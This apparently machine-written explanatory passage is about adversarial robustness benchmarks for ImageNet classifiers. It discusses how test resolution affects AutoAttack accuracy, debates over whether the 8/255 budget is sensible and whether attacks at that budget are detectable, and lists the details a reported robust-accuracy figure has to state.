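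The balance changes at 8/255. These are AutoAttack results for ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, trained at 4/255 and 224 pixels:

| Test budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

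At 320 pixels, the model gains 0.5 points at 4/255 but loses 2.5 at 8/255. Singh and colleagues suggest that at high resolution, as the budget grows, the attack gains strength faster than the model gains accuracy. At 8/255, the benefit appears only at 256 pixels and is 0.6 points, or about 30 of the 5,000 photographs. In their conference slides, they nevertheless describe the benefit as extending to 8/255.

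Higher resolution may also have raised the record accuracy at 4/255. Wang and colleagues finished training their billion-parameter model with a short stage at 336 pixels, so they probably measured its 71.0% at that size. The previous record was 59.6%, from a Swin-L trained at 224 pixels. If resolution added a point or two, it would account for only a small part of the 11.4-point lead.

### Is 8/255 a sensible budget?

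In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that a simple detector can catch them. They reason that an attack someone would notice and block is a poor guide to practical risk. Detection also gets easier as resolution rises, they argue, so the problem should be worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They worry that an unrealistically strong benchmark will discourage useful defences.

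Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Attacks leave traces in the strengths of these waves, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) learns to recognise them. One version examines only the image, and another examines the network's internal features. They attacked WideResNet-28-10 models with ordinary training and took 1,500 samples for each attack. The image-only version missed these shares of the attacked images:

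| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |

The detector does little better than guessing on DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools the model. It catches PGD as easily as it catches AutoAttack, so the objection applies generally to attacks that use the full L-infinity budget.

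The image-only detector's low miss rates make it look better than it is. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If they tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, these scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 35% to 40% of clean ImageNet images. The version that uses the network's features missed at most 0.33% of AutoAttack images on ImageNet at these two sizes, and the same calculation puts its false alarm rate below 1%.

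The larger problem is that the experiment used models without adversarial training. A tiny change can fool such a model, so an attack that looks for the smallest change leaves almost nothing to detect. Successful attacks on a robust model have to make larger changes, which might make DeepFool easy to detect too. The attackers also did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could search for images that fool both the classifier and the detector, and Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defence with this kind of adapted attack. The experiment also used images of at most 128 pixels, smaller than the usual size for ImageNet.

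Defenders of fixed budgets can also reject the premise that the attacker should be stealthy. In the paper that introduced RobustBench, which predates this criticism, Croce and colleagues define the allowed perturbations as ones that should leave the true label unchanged, and don't require them to be hard to detect. If a photograph still shows a husky, a stable classifier should still label it "husky", even if another program could detect the altered pixels. Croce and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, and point to uses outside security, such as models that transfer better to new tasks or are easier to interpret. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* likewise describes adversarial training as making classifications stable in a narrowly defined sense.

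On this reading, robust accuracy at 8/255 measures worst-case stability. The detection results don't undermine that use, but they do count against presenting the figure as the chance that a real attack succeeds. The same defence works equally well for 4/255 or 6/255, so it gives no reason to prefer 8/255. The limit should depend on whether the correct label still applies to the changed image, and the CIFAR-10 bird that becomes a deer shows that 8/255 can be too much for some images.

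Stability of this kind is also a poor guide to other kinds of robustness. Kang and colleagues scored their ImageNet-100 models against six other attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image warping. As the maximum training budget increased from 8/255 to 32/255, the L-infinity score rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score on the other six fell from 42.2 to 31.8. Stability also doesn't make a model classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* showed 60 people generated images on which pairs of robust models disagreed, and asked them to choose between the two models' answers. The four models, all trained at 4/255, predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The majority view of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time.

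### What a reported figure must state

A figure at 8/255 is usable if a reader can tell which other figures it matches. That takes the following items, filled in here for two of the models discussed earlier:

| Item | MadryLab's ResNet-50 | Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 19.52% | 33.2% |
| Clean accuracy on the same images | 47.91% | 71.7% |
| Dataset and classes | ImageNet-1k, all 1,000 | ImageNet-1k, all 1,000 |
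| Training budget, and whether it varied | 8/255 for every image | 4/255 for every image, then 8/255 for the last 25 epochs |
| Training attack | Untargeted | Untargeted APGD, 2 steps |
| Test budget and norm | 8/255, L-infinity | 8/255, L-infinity |
| Test attack and its settings | Untargeted PGD-100, steps of 0.2/255 | Standard AutoAttack |
| What counts as an error | Any wrong class | Any wrong class |
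| Number and choice of test images | Not stated, probably all 50,000 | The 5,000 RobustBench images |
| Image size at test time | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
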